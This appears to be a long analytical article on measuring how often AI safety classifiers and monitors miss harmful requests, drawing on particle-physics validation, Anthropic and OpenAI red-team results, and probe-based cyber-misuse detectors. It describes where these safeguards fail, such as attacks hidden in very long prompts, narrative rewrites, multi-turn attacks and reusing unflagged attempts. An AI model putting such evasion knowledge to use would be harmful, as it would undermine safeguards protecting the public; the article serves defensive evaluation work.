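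They simulated a particle that decays into three others, two of which come from a short-lived intermediate particle. The two control channels had different intermediate particles. They assumed that the rate of one control decay was known to within 3% and the ratio of the two control rates to within 1%. They then trained a neural network, combined with a standard optimisation method called linear programming, to find the efficiency error that would most distort the measurement of interest while keeping the control channels within those limits. The error could depend in any way on two chosen variables, such as the momenta of two of the particles.

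The size of the possible hidden error depended on how much the particles from the decay of interest overlapped in momentum and angle with those in the control channels. The intermediate particles in the control channels had about 0.6 and 0.7 times the mass of the parent. When the decay of interest involved a similar or larger mass, the overlap was large and almost no hidden error was possible. The possible error grew as the mass fell below 0.6 times the parent's. In these cases the search found efficiencies that were wrong for a large fraction of the decays of interest but nearly right for the control decays.

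These errors went undetected because the checks used only the total rate of each control channel. Golutvin and colleagues also calculated the effect of breaking the control channel down by transverse momentum and angle. The error then appeared as a strong trend, which physicists would have noticed in a real LHCb analysis with hundreds of thousands of control decays. An error could still go undetected if it affected a region with few control decays, or if it depended on an unexpected combination of variables.

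The control channel worked well in another case from the study. LHCb had measured P₅′, which describes the angles of particles in a rare decay, and found that it differed from the prediction of the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics. Without a control channel, an efficiency error could shift P₅′ by 0.24, roughly the size of the discrepancy. But the same error would shift the control channel measurement by 0.15, a hundred times its uncertainty. When the researchers searched only for errors consistent with the control channel, the largest shift in P₅′ they found was about 0.01. They considered only errors that vary linearly with the muons' transverse momentum and used a simplified simulation, so this does not rule out every efficiency error.

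The biology filter shows how easily an overall check can fail. Suppose the company updates the filter and tests it again on 1,000 benign questions in the original 80/15/5 mix. The new version catches 99.5% of short English questions instead of 98%, but no very long ones:

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, benign mix | 93.9% | 93.1% |
| Detection rate, harmful mix | 67.4% | 47.9% |

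The drop of 0.8 points on benign questions is about one standard error, so the new filter would probably pass. But its miss rate on harmful requests has risen from 32.6% to 52.1%. A breakdown by length would expose the problem, because the filter would have flagged none of the 50 very long questions. The company would not have this breakdown if it had not thought to separate requests by length.

A validation check can also pass because the efficiencies are right and the mistake is elsewhere. LHCb compared how often a B meson decays into a kaon and two muons with how often it decays into a kaon and two electrons. The Standard Model predicts that this ratio, R_K, is very close to 1. *Test of lepton universality in beauty-quark decays* (2021) reported 0.846, which is 3.1 standard deviations below the prediction. The physicists had tested their efficiencies on a common control decay whose equivalent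 ratio should also be 1. *Test of lepton flavour universality in b→sℓ⁺ℓ⁻ decays* (2021) gives the result as 0.981 ± 0.020. The physicists also broke the control ratio down by several variables and estimated that any remaining efficiency errors would affect R_K by no more than the uncertainty already allowed for.

A new analysis in December 2022 nevertheless found an R_K of 0.949, in agreement with the Standard Model. *b→sℓℓ and Lepton Universality at LHCb* (Langenbruch, 2023) attributes most of the change to particles misidentified as electrons. Stricter identification moved R_K by about 0.064, and accounting for the remaining misidentified particles moved it by another 0.038. The control decay is far more common than the rare one, so a similar number of misidentified particles would hardly have affected it.

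LHCb now checks for this by repeating the measurement with different identification requirements. In the 2022 analysis, the physicists left misidentified particles out of their model and progressively tightened the electron requirements. R_K levelled off at a value consistent with the main result. *Measurement of the branching fraction ratio R_K at large dilepton invariant mass* (2025) also repeats its measurement under varying requirements.

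A company could check its own estimate by repeating it at several thresholds. Dividing the number of correct flags by the detection rate should give the same number of harmful requests at each threshold. If the number falls as the threshold rises, some of the flags counted as correct may be false alarms, or the detection rates may be wrong. Agreement is encouraging, but the estimates can agree and still all be too low. This happens when some harmful requests score so close to zero that they raise no flag at any of the thresholds, and the control sample contains none like them.

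## Red-team tests at Anthropic and OpenAI: harmful requests supplied on purpose

A company that cannot find enough harmful requests in its traffic can pay people to write them. Each one the classifier fails to flag is a miss. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results from such tests. Some of their figures are detection rates and others only resemble them, but all were measured on requests that testers chose to write.

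### Thresholds from ordinary chats

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the oldest, one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the model's answer without the request. The second uses an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request. The third is a cascade, in which a small exchange classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The fourth, the production-grade system, screens traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal states of the model answering the user. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

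The researchers set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They set the threshold of the cascade's larger classifier the same way, but set the smaller one's so that it would send the vast majority of harmful examples from internal red-teaming to the larger one. As with the biology filter, later stages can't catch what the first stage misses, whereas a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation.

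The refusal rates on production traffic were 0.073% for the oldest design, 0.038% for the exchange classifier, 0.036% for the cascade and 0.050% for the production-grade system. The first two are the most directly comparable because both refused 0.1% of WildChat queries. The oldest design's production rate was 73% of its WildChat rate. Applying that ratio to the exchange classifier would have predicted nearly twice the refusals that occurred. Even for false alarms, then, each classifier needed its own measurement on the traffic where it would run.

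*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the paper, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. In the paper, it is the share of all production queries that the system would have refused during a month-long trial. At that flag rate, correct flags make up at most 0.05% of traffic and the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%, but the flag rate does not limit the number of misses.

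The summary also describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which had increased refusals by 0.38%. The drop is 32% when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of that older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

### Discoveries per query

To study misses, Anthropic gave red-teamers access to each system and eight questions about such weapons. It paid more for jailbreaks that worked on more of the questions, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Language models graded the answers against a checklist, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on at least six of the eight questions.

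| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production-grade | about 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is a discovery rate of 0.0005%, not a miss rate. The numerator counts methods of attack, and the denominator counts every query used to look for them, including failed attempts and queries the model itself refused. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 harmful queries. The classifier flags 9,000, and from the other 1,000 the tester works out one attack that succeeds on six questions. The miss rate is 10% and the discovery rate is 0.01%. If the tester then uses the attack another 10,000 times and the classifier flags none of them, the miss rate rises to 55% and the discovery rate falls by half.

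The classifier also affects the denominator. Anthropic counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for something else. That rule could also exclude a tester who learned to avoid nearly all flags.

The paper also gives a figure much closer to a miss rate. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best version of the probe, used alone, let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. That is roughly 2,800 times the production-grade system's discovery rate. The researchers sensibly used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. But they cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the figure does not cover very long inputs, and these attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

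An attack success rate is also lower than a miss rate if some attacks fail for other reasons. Figures for Anthropic's first classifiers show how to correct for this. According to Anthropic, they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Among attacks that would otherwise have worked, the classifiers therefore missed

4.4 / 86 = 5.1%

This is a real miss rate, but only for that collection of attacks.

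### Testing 1 in 198,000 against 13 in 695,000

Discovery rates can still show whether one system is harder to break than another. The production-grade system's rate is about 27% of the oldest design's, but both rest on small counts. Suppose the two systems really had the same discovery rate. Given the total of 14 vulnerabilities, the number found in the production-grade system would follow a binomial distribution, as in Ranucci's calculation, with

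ρ = 198 / (198 + 695) = 0.222

The expected number is 3.1, and the probability of finding one or none is

P(0 or 1 | 14, ρ) = 0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.030 + 0.119 = 0.149

So if the systems were equally robust, testers would see a result at least this favourable to the new one about 15% of the time. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 1 in 14 runs from 0.18% to 33.9%. Converting each end to a ratio of means and adjusting for the different numbers of queries gives

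ratio of discovery rates = [p / (1 − p)] × (695 / 198)

or between 0.006 and 1.8. The new system could be more than a hundred times harder to break than the old one, or somewhat easier.

A single discovery changes the p-value substantially. If testers had found no vulnerabilities in the production-grade system, the p-value would have been 0.038. If they had sent twice as many queries and found two vulnerabilities, it would have been about 0.05.

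The same test gives a p-value of 0.25 for the exchange classifier against the oldest design, so these counts provide little support for Anthropic's statement that the exchange classifier "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half." For the cascade, the p-value is 0.11. The three newer systems all read the answer together with the request, and pooling them gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and a p-value of 0.045. This is some evidence that the shared design helps, but it is weaker than the p-value implies, because this grouping was one of several possible and was chosen after seeing the counts.

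All these p-values assume that discoveries are independent. A red-teamer who finds one working attack will probably submit variations on it, and people on the same programme may share ideas. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest design were variants of six ideas, the comparison would be 1 against 6 and the p-value would be 0.52.

The number of queries is also a rough measure of effort. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming the production-grade system and sent about 114 queries an hour, so few of the queries can have been carefully considered. A tester running a script can add thousands of queries to the denominator in an afternoon.

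The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic stopped deducting queries from a budget of credits, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with the grading checklists. It also raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question and lowered them for less general ones. Queries that used no credits could lower the discovery rate, while better information could raise it. The systems protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue, for the first two systems, that the difference in models matters little because the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is.

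### Discovery times and universal jailbreaks

The paper has other evidence that the newer systems are harder to break. Four attacks on the oldest design got all eight questions answered, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. No attack submitted to the bounty programme got all eight questions answered against the cascade or the production-grade system.

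This is weak evidence for the production-grade system taken alone, because testers sent it far fewer queries. Even if that system had the same rate of such attacks as the oldest design, there would be a 37% chance (0.778^4) that all four would fall in the oldest design's 695,000 queries.

A bounty programme can miss attacks that exist. The programme for the cascade produced no attack that worked on all the questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

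Testers needed 30 hours to find the one vulnerability in the production-grade system, which the paper notes is the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the minimum tends to fall as the number of discoveries rises. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the quickest of 13 discoveries would take 2.3 hours on average, while a single discovery would take 30. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took a mean of 33 hours to find, so the production-grade system does not stand out by mean discovery time.

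Anthropic's newer systems are probably harder to break than the oldest one, but the evidence does not establish that the production-grade system is more robust than the cascade or the exchange classifier.

### Whether two detectors miss the same requests

Anthropic combined a probe with an external classifier partly because the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues scored the 7,000 red-team exchanges with the probe and with two external classifiers of different sizes. They calculated Spearman rank correlations, which measure how similarly two detectors rank the same cases by how suspicious they are. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger external classifier than between the two external classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger external classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone, and did better than averaging the scores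 of the two external classifiers.

Tag-and-probe overstates the detection rate when the same cases are easy for both detectors. A probe should be a better second detector than another external classifier, but some dependence will probably remain because the researchers trained all three on the same kind of data.

A rank correlation cannot give the size of the bias, because it covers the whole range of scores. Two detectors could disagree about the order of thousands of obvious attacks, which lowers the correlation, and still miss the same 50 disguised ones. The useful figure for estimating misses is the share of attacks that both detectors miss at their operating thresholds, compared with the product of their separate miss rates. The researchers also chose the weights in each average to minimise successful attacks on the same exchanges they used to compare the averages, which makes the combinations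 look a little better than they would on new attacks. However, equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the external classifier.

### OpenAI's recall figures

OpenAI publishes detection rates directly. To prepare for models that could help experts create new biological threats, it devised six tasks based on possible attacks and had red-teamers attempt them. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives "an early 93.5% recall on key prompts" from these attempts, so the safeguards missed 6.5% of those prompts.

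The figure is reported without the number of prompts. With 200 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval would be 89.2% to 96.2%, and with 2,000 it would be 92.3% to 94.5%. Both intervals assume that the prompts are independent. The result also depends on which prompts OpenAI considered key.

The card reports separately on OpenAI's misuse monitor, which has two tiers, like the invented system with the biology filter. The first tier picks out content about biology or cybersecurity, and the second decides whether it breaks the rules. OpenAI tested both tiers together on three kinds of material: borderline or plausibly high-risk cases derived from production traffic, conversations from its investigations team, and synthetic examples of behaviour that it had not observed in production. The miss rates follow from the published recall:

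| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 12.3% | 25.1% |
| Generation | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Overall | 5.2% | 19.4% |

Presumably "overall" means that the monitor flagged either the user's prompt or the model's response. In that case, the table also shows how strongly the two checks depend on each other. If their misses were independent, both checks would miss 12.3% × 10.3% = 1.3% of biology cases and 25.1% × 20.2% = 5.1% of cybersecurity cases. The actual shares are about four times as high. In cybersecurity, the monitor missed the prompt in nearly every case where it missed the response, so checking the prompt as well reduced misses by less than one percentage point.

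The overall figures are averages over the three kinds of material, weighted by how many examples of each OpenAI chose to include. OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult, which would make recall lower than it is for ordinary misuse. But the investigators may have found some of their conversations through earlier versions of the monitor, which would raise recall. The synthetic examples fill gaps in the other two sources. A behaviour may be absent from the production data because nobody attempts it or because the monitor misses it, and readers cannot tell which from the recall figure.

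OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, describes a monitor test with the same three kinds of material. Its section on biological threats does not repeat the 93.5% figure. It does include a test by SecureBio, an organisation that assesses the biological risks of AI models, using one set of requests that a model should refuse and another of benign ones:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
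|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, of benign requests | 99% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 33.8% of the requests in SecureBio's harmful set, while the monitor missed 5.2% on OpenAI's own biology test. SecureBio counted refusals by the model as well as blocks by the classifiers, which should have lowered its miss rate. The two organisations probably define harmful requests differently, and SecureBio noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol gave varied in risk. Even so, the gap shows that either number can mislead when quoted without the test it came from.

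GPT-6 Astra refused more of both sets. Its false-alarm rate in this test was 4.7%, almost a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's production-grade system. But benign questions in a biology test resemble harmful ones much more than ordinary traffic does, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's classifiers are more intrusive.

A company can also learn what its classifiers contribute by testing a model without them. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied versions of a later model with and without its biological classifiers. In a test about evading screening, an early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests, while every version with full safeguards refused the task. The classifiers were presumably stopping nearly all of these requests by themselves. Testing only the complete system would not have revealed how rarely the model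 itself refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

### How closely red-team prompts resemble misuse

There are good reasons to think that red-team prompts are harder to catch than real misuse. Testers know that they face a classifier, and companies pay them to beat it. OpenAI let outside testers of GPT-5.6 read its monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels, which ordinary users cannot do. It also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks. Most people who misuse a model lack this help and are less patient. If red-team prompts were harder in every respect, a detection rate measured on them would be a lower bound on the rate for real misuse.

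However, prompts that are hard for a person to devise can be easy for a classifier to flag. The classifier that Kramár and colleagues tested caught a larger share of short attacks with a known jailbreak applied than of short, direct ones. The text of a well-known jailbreak may reveal that the request is harmful. Similarly, a classifier developed using red-team data could be better at catching red-teamers than at catching someone who asks a plain question in unfamiliar words.

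The testers' tasks also differ from an attacker's. Anthropic asked for answers to eight set questions and paid most for a single method that worked on all of them. Testers therefore had little reason to pursue a trick that worked on only one question, although a real attacker might need only one answer.

OpenAI gives less weight to single answers because its threat model for biology assumes that an attacker would need help at many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would hinder them. How much protection this gives depends on whether misses are independent. If they are, and the miss rate is 5.2%, the chance that three requests in a row go unflagged is about 0.014%. A jailbreak that works on every request removes that protection, because once the first request succeeds, the others probably will too.

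Such jailbreaks exist, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's own best automated attack succeeded on 10.0% of cybersecurity tasks at first and on none after the company strengthened its safeguards. Because OpenAI already knew about that attack, the 0% is not an estimate of how often a new one would succeed.

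Testers' findings also depend on what they can see. For GPT-6 Astra, four private organisations were told which safeguards had blocked their requests, and they found no jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one. OpenAI reports that its internal searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, so the four organisations' result alone would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

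Red-teaming has a clear advantage over scoring a stored set of prompts because it tests the whole system. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks even when the classifier worked. Testers who use the live system can run into both kinds of miss in the earlier formula, u + (1 − u)v, whereas running the classifier on a file of prompts measures only v.

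Testers can also supply cases for strata that a company's control sample lacks. If a company worries about attacks disguised as narratives, it can commission 1,000 of them and, if the prompts are independent, measure the miss rate for that stratum to within about three percentage points. It would still need to know how common such attacks are in real misuse. Its own records may be a poor guide, because much of the harmful material in them can come from testers, as it did in Anthropic's search of its contractors' exchanges.

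## Cyber-misuse detectors tested on traffic unlike their calibration set

A company usually sets its classifier's threshold on one dataset and then runs the classifier on traffic that differs from it. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested the effect of this difference by fixing a detector's threshold and then running the detector on new data. The new data included labeled harmful and benign cases, so the researchers could measure how much the miss rate and the false-alarm rate each changed.

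### How the Iris Cyber Probe got its threshold

Alfano and colleagues published the Iris Cyber Probe in November 2026. It reads the internal states of Beam, Reflection AI's language model, at every token. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model has. It carries a summary of the conversation forward, so each score depends on earlier text.

The researchers trained and tested the detector on traces, their term for conversations in which an AI agent uses tools. They divided every trace into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model chose the chunks and labelled them harmful or harmless by answering a fixed set of policy questions.

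Users' requests and the agent's own output tend to get different scores, so the probe has a threshold for each. The researchers first chose a pair of thresholds that flagged the same share of benign chunks of both kinds. They then moved the two up or down together until at most 5% of 3,846 benign validation traces contained a flag anywhere. After that they left the thresholds alone, and applied them to three sets of benign data:

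| Benign data | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Test traces, from the same sources as the validation traces | 3,454 | 5.44% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 3,217 | 0.56% |
| Isolated security requests | 750 | 5.73% |

The first figure is about what was expected from the calibration. Because many of the traces are related, its standard error is 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.39 if they were independent.

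The rate on ordinary coding sessions is a tenth as high, probably because programmers' everyday work looks much less like an attack than the deliberately challenging validation traces do. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-alarm rate on new benign data. Here the calibration did not transfer, but users' sessions raised fewer false alarms than intended. A company that calibrated to 5% on the coding sessions would have chosen a lower threshold and flagged more than 5.73% of the security requests.

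The researchers also measured detection at the same thresholds:

| Harmful data | Number | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks in test traces | 25,004 | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Isolated requests | 1,000 | 78.7% | 21.3% |

The isolated requests come from CyberSecEval, a set of security tests published by Meta. The miss rate on these requests was three times that on the test set, while the false-alarm rate was only 0.29 points higher, well within sampling error. An analyst who checked only the benign requests would have concluded that nothing had changed.

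### Traces, chunks and requests

That comparison mixes units, because the 5.44% counts whole traces, the 93.1% counts chunks and the other two figures count single requests. A long trace gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the arithmetic for n independent chances with a false-alarm probability of p each:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

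If each chunk has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of benign traces with 10 chunks will have at least one. In wholly benign traces, the Iris probe flagged 0.80% of chunks. The published counts imply that these traces had about 13 labelled chunks each, so if errors were independent, about 10% of the traces would have had at least one flag. The actual share was 5.44%, which suggests that false alarms tend to occur together in the same traces.

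The probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled benign in traces that also contained harmful ones. When the researchers read some of these chunks, many appeared to be harmful, so the labelling model had probably mislabelled some of the apparent false alarms.

Comparing requests with requests gives a different picture:

| | Harmful, missed | Benign, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Requests within test traces | 5.3% | 10.5% |
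| Isolated requests | 21.3% | 5.73% |

In these units the false-alarm rate nearly halved and the miss rate quadrupled. Both rates would move in these directions if every isolated request scored lower than it would have in a trace. An analyst might then hope to work out the new miss rate from the new false-alarm rate by assuming that harmful and benign scores dropped by the same amount.

These figures allow a rough test of that assumption. Suppose that scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. On requests within traces, a detection rate of 94.7% puts the threshold 1.62 standard deviations below the harmful mean, and a false-alarm rate of 10.5% puts it 1.25 above the benign mean. The two means are therefore 2.87 standard deviations apart. An equal drop in all scores would preserve that gap. On isolated requests, a false-alarm rate of 5.73% puts the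 threshold 1.58 above the benign mean, so it should be

2.87 − 1.58 = 1.29

standard deviations below the harmful mean. The predicted miss rate is 9.8%, less than half the actual 21.3%. Normal curves are only an approximation, but correcting the mislabelled chunks would lower the 10.5% and make the prediction worse. Harmful requests must have lost more of their score than benign ones did.

### Six detectors with the same false-alarm limit

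Alfano and colleagues calibrated several other detectors on the same benign validation traces, with the same 5% limit. Two are simpler probes and three are general-purpose language models that score each chunk after reading the company's policy:

| Detector | Benign traces flagged | Harmful traces missed | Harmful chunks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 5.44% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Probe without memory | 5.27% | 7.3% | 16.7% |
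| Attention probe | 6.02% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.27% | 9.3% | 39.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.85% | 7.4% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.75% | 14.2% | 48.0% |

The probe without memory and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged the same share of benign test traces, but GLM missed more than twice as many harmful chunks. This is a real case of the earlier example, in which two classifiers had identical benign scores. Someone who saw only the first column would probably guess that DeepSeek's model was slightly less sensitive than the others, and could not tell that it missed nearly half the harmful chunks.

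The detectors differ much less on whole traces, because a trace counts as detected if the detector flags any part of it. That is a lenient standard for a company that wants to intervene in time. Of the 2,828 harmful traces, the Iris probe first flagged 279 before the first harmful chunk, 1,586 during it and 795 after it. It never flagged the other 168.

The language models did comparatively well on the isolated requests. Kimi K3 caught 75.5% of the harmful ones, close to the Iris probe's 78.7%, and flagged only 2.93% of the benign ones. The Iris probe's large lead on chunks from long traces therefore did not carry over to isolated requests, which it had not been trained on.

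### Results by data source

The overall rates on the test set are also averages over four sources of traces. Reflection AI generated some traces with an automated attacker, collected others from deployment and obtained the rest from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake.

| Source | Traces | Harmful traces missed | Benign traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks and harmless tasks | 2,145 | 2.2% | 2.48% |
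| Deployment | 3,277 | 7.5% | 6.93% |
| Gray Swan | 431 | 10.2% | 19.30% |
| Handshake | 429 | 1.9% | 9.64% |

The false-alarm rate was nearly four times as high on the Handshake traces as on the synthetic ones, while the miss rate was about the same. The deployment traces had a lower false-alarm rate than the Handshake traces but almost four times the miss rate. The Gray Swan false-alarm rate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 points, but the other differences are too large to be mostly noise.

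A developer who tested only on synthetic traces would have reported a miss rate less than a third of the rate on deployment traces. The relative gap was just as wide at a stricter setting, where the researchers allowed the probe to flag only 1% of benign validation traces. At that setting, the probe missed 7.9% of harmful synthetic traces and 27.3% of harmful deployment traces.

Synthetic tests can also favour a detector that does worse on other traffic. The researchers trained one version of the probe only on synthetic traces and another on a mixture of all sources. They measured how well each separated harmful from benign chunks at false-alarm rates below 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The synthetic-only version scored slightly higher on synthetic traces (0.937 against 0.930) but lower on deployment and vendor traces (0.698 against 0.836).

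### Replaying recorded attacks

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which adapts its attempts to the system it is attacking. Shade made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours, and 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts through the Iris probe. The probe flagged 1,171 before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer, leaving 87 unflagged, or 0.56% of all attempts.

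As with Anthropic's first classifiers, the miss rate comes from dividing by the attacks that would otherwise have worked:

87 / 1,282 = 6.8%

This is close to the 6.9% of harmful chunks that the probe missed in the test traces, although the attacks came from a different source.

The 87 misses were concentrated in a few behaviours. Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 behaviours. The probe caught every successful attack on 61 of these, and all the misses came from the other 16. If each of the 77 had had the same number of successes and the misses had been spread at random, about 53 would have had at least one miss.

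Shade attacked Beam without the probe and got no feedback on which attempts the probe would flag. An attacker with that feedback could drop the 1,195 successful attempts that raise flags and reuse the other 87. The 0.56% is therefore good evidence about attackers who do not know of the probe, but an attacker who can adapt would probably do better, perhaps much better.

### Google DeepMind's separation of training, validation and test data

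The Iris probe's main test set came from the same sources as its calibration data. Google DeepMind avoided this when it developed its probes for Gemini. The first section gave Kramár and colleagues' miss rates for the probe they selected. Their January 2026 study also compares that probe with other designs and describes the data used to develop each one before the test.

The training set contained short prompts, including attacks, and some multi-turn conversations. The validation set, used to choose the threshold, contained only ordinary short prompts and short, direct attacks. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google product, and the ordinary validation and test prompts came from another. None of the ordinary validation prompts were about coding, but all of the ordinary test prompts were. For most probes, long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten as narratives appeared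 only in the test set.

The threshold minimised a weighted average of error rates. With F for the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts and M for the miss rate on short attacks, it was

validation error = (50F + 5M) / 55

So one percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten percentage points of misses. In a million requests, 0.1% of them misuse, that equates 9,990 false alarms with 100 misses. Under the rule, one miss therefore counted about as much as 100 false alarms.

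These are the false-alarm rates on the test data for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers prompted to act as a classifier:

| Benign prompts | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
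| Multi-turn security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

And these are the miss rates:

| Harmful prompts | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, direct attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
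| Attacks rewritten as narratives | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Some of these sets are small. The false-alarm rates on multi-turn security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the set probably contained 61 conversations. The selected probe's 11.5% would then be 7 false alarms in 61 conversations, with a 95% Wilson interval of 5.7% to 21.8%.

### Long prompts and the shifts that remained

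The attention probe's results on long prompts show that testing a detector only on benign traffic can make it look better than it is. The probe raised no false alarms on 812 very long benign prompts, so by the rule of three its false-alarm rate there is below 0.4%. But it missed 87.9% of the attacks in long prompts.

Both results have the same cause. The benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly source code, and the harmful ones were built similarly, with a harmful request inserted. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a prompt that long. The averaging probe takes the mean score over all tokens, so the harmful request barely changes the result. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but evidently not enough to offset the dilution. With so much surrounding code, the score rarely crosses the threshold, whether or not the prompt contains an attack.

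The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. This reduced the miss rate on long attacks to 3.0% without training on long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts supplied the missing overlap directly. That probe missed 1.3% of long attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much.

Taking a maximum carries the opposite risk, false positives, because each additional token is another chance to cross the threshold. One variant missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.1% of long benign prompts, compared with only 1.1% of ordinary short ones. Counting that variant's flags on long benign prompts would have revealed the problem immediately.

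Better designs also reduced misses on known jailbreaks from 70.5% to 2.4%. They helped less with multi-turn attacks and hardly at all with narratives. Another variant missed only 5.4% of multi-turn attacks and 14.2% of narratives, but it flagged 75.4% of the harmless multi-turn conversations, which would make it unusable for security professionals. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer attacks of both kinds than the selected probe but raised more false alarms on harmless security discussions. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

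A summary figure can hide missed attacks. The attention probe and the selected probe had similar weighted test errors in the paper, 3.53% and 2.64%, although one of the probes missed nearly nine in ten long attacks. The weighted error depends heavily on false alarms from ordinary prompts.

The same is true of decisions about the threshold. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, which favoured higher thresholds. For the selected design the consequences were:

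| | Weight of 5 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Narratives missed | 42.5% | 69.6% |

Cutting false alarms by half a point cost 8 points of detection on short attacks and 27 on narratives. The validation data included short attacks but no narratives, so a developer who relied on it would have seen only the smaller loss. (The weights also influenced which of 100 trained copies the researchers selected, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.)

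This problem affects even the choice among the 100 copies of each design, which differed only in their random starting values. The researchers picked the copy with the lowest validation error, but another copy was often much better on the test data.

### Thresholds for detectors of hijacked agents

The two companies set their thresholds at least partly on benign data, while Abbasi and colleagues used harmful data. They worked with AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark of agent sessions in which planted instructions sometimes redirect the agent. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data.

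A logistic regression caught 77.1% of new attacks from the same benchmark, while a small recurrent neural network caught only 68.2%. With 831 test attacks, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, too small to explain the network's shortfall. The network probably gave higher scores to attacks it had been trained on than to new ones. Setting the threshold on attacks kept out of training would avoid this particular error.

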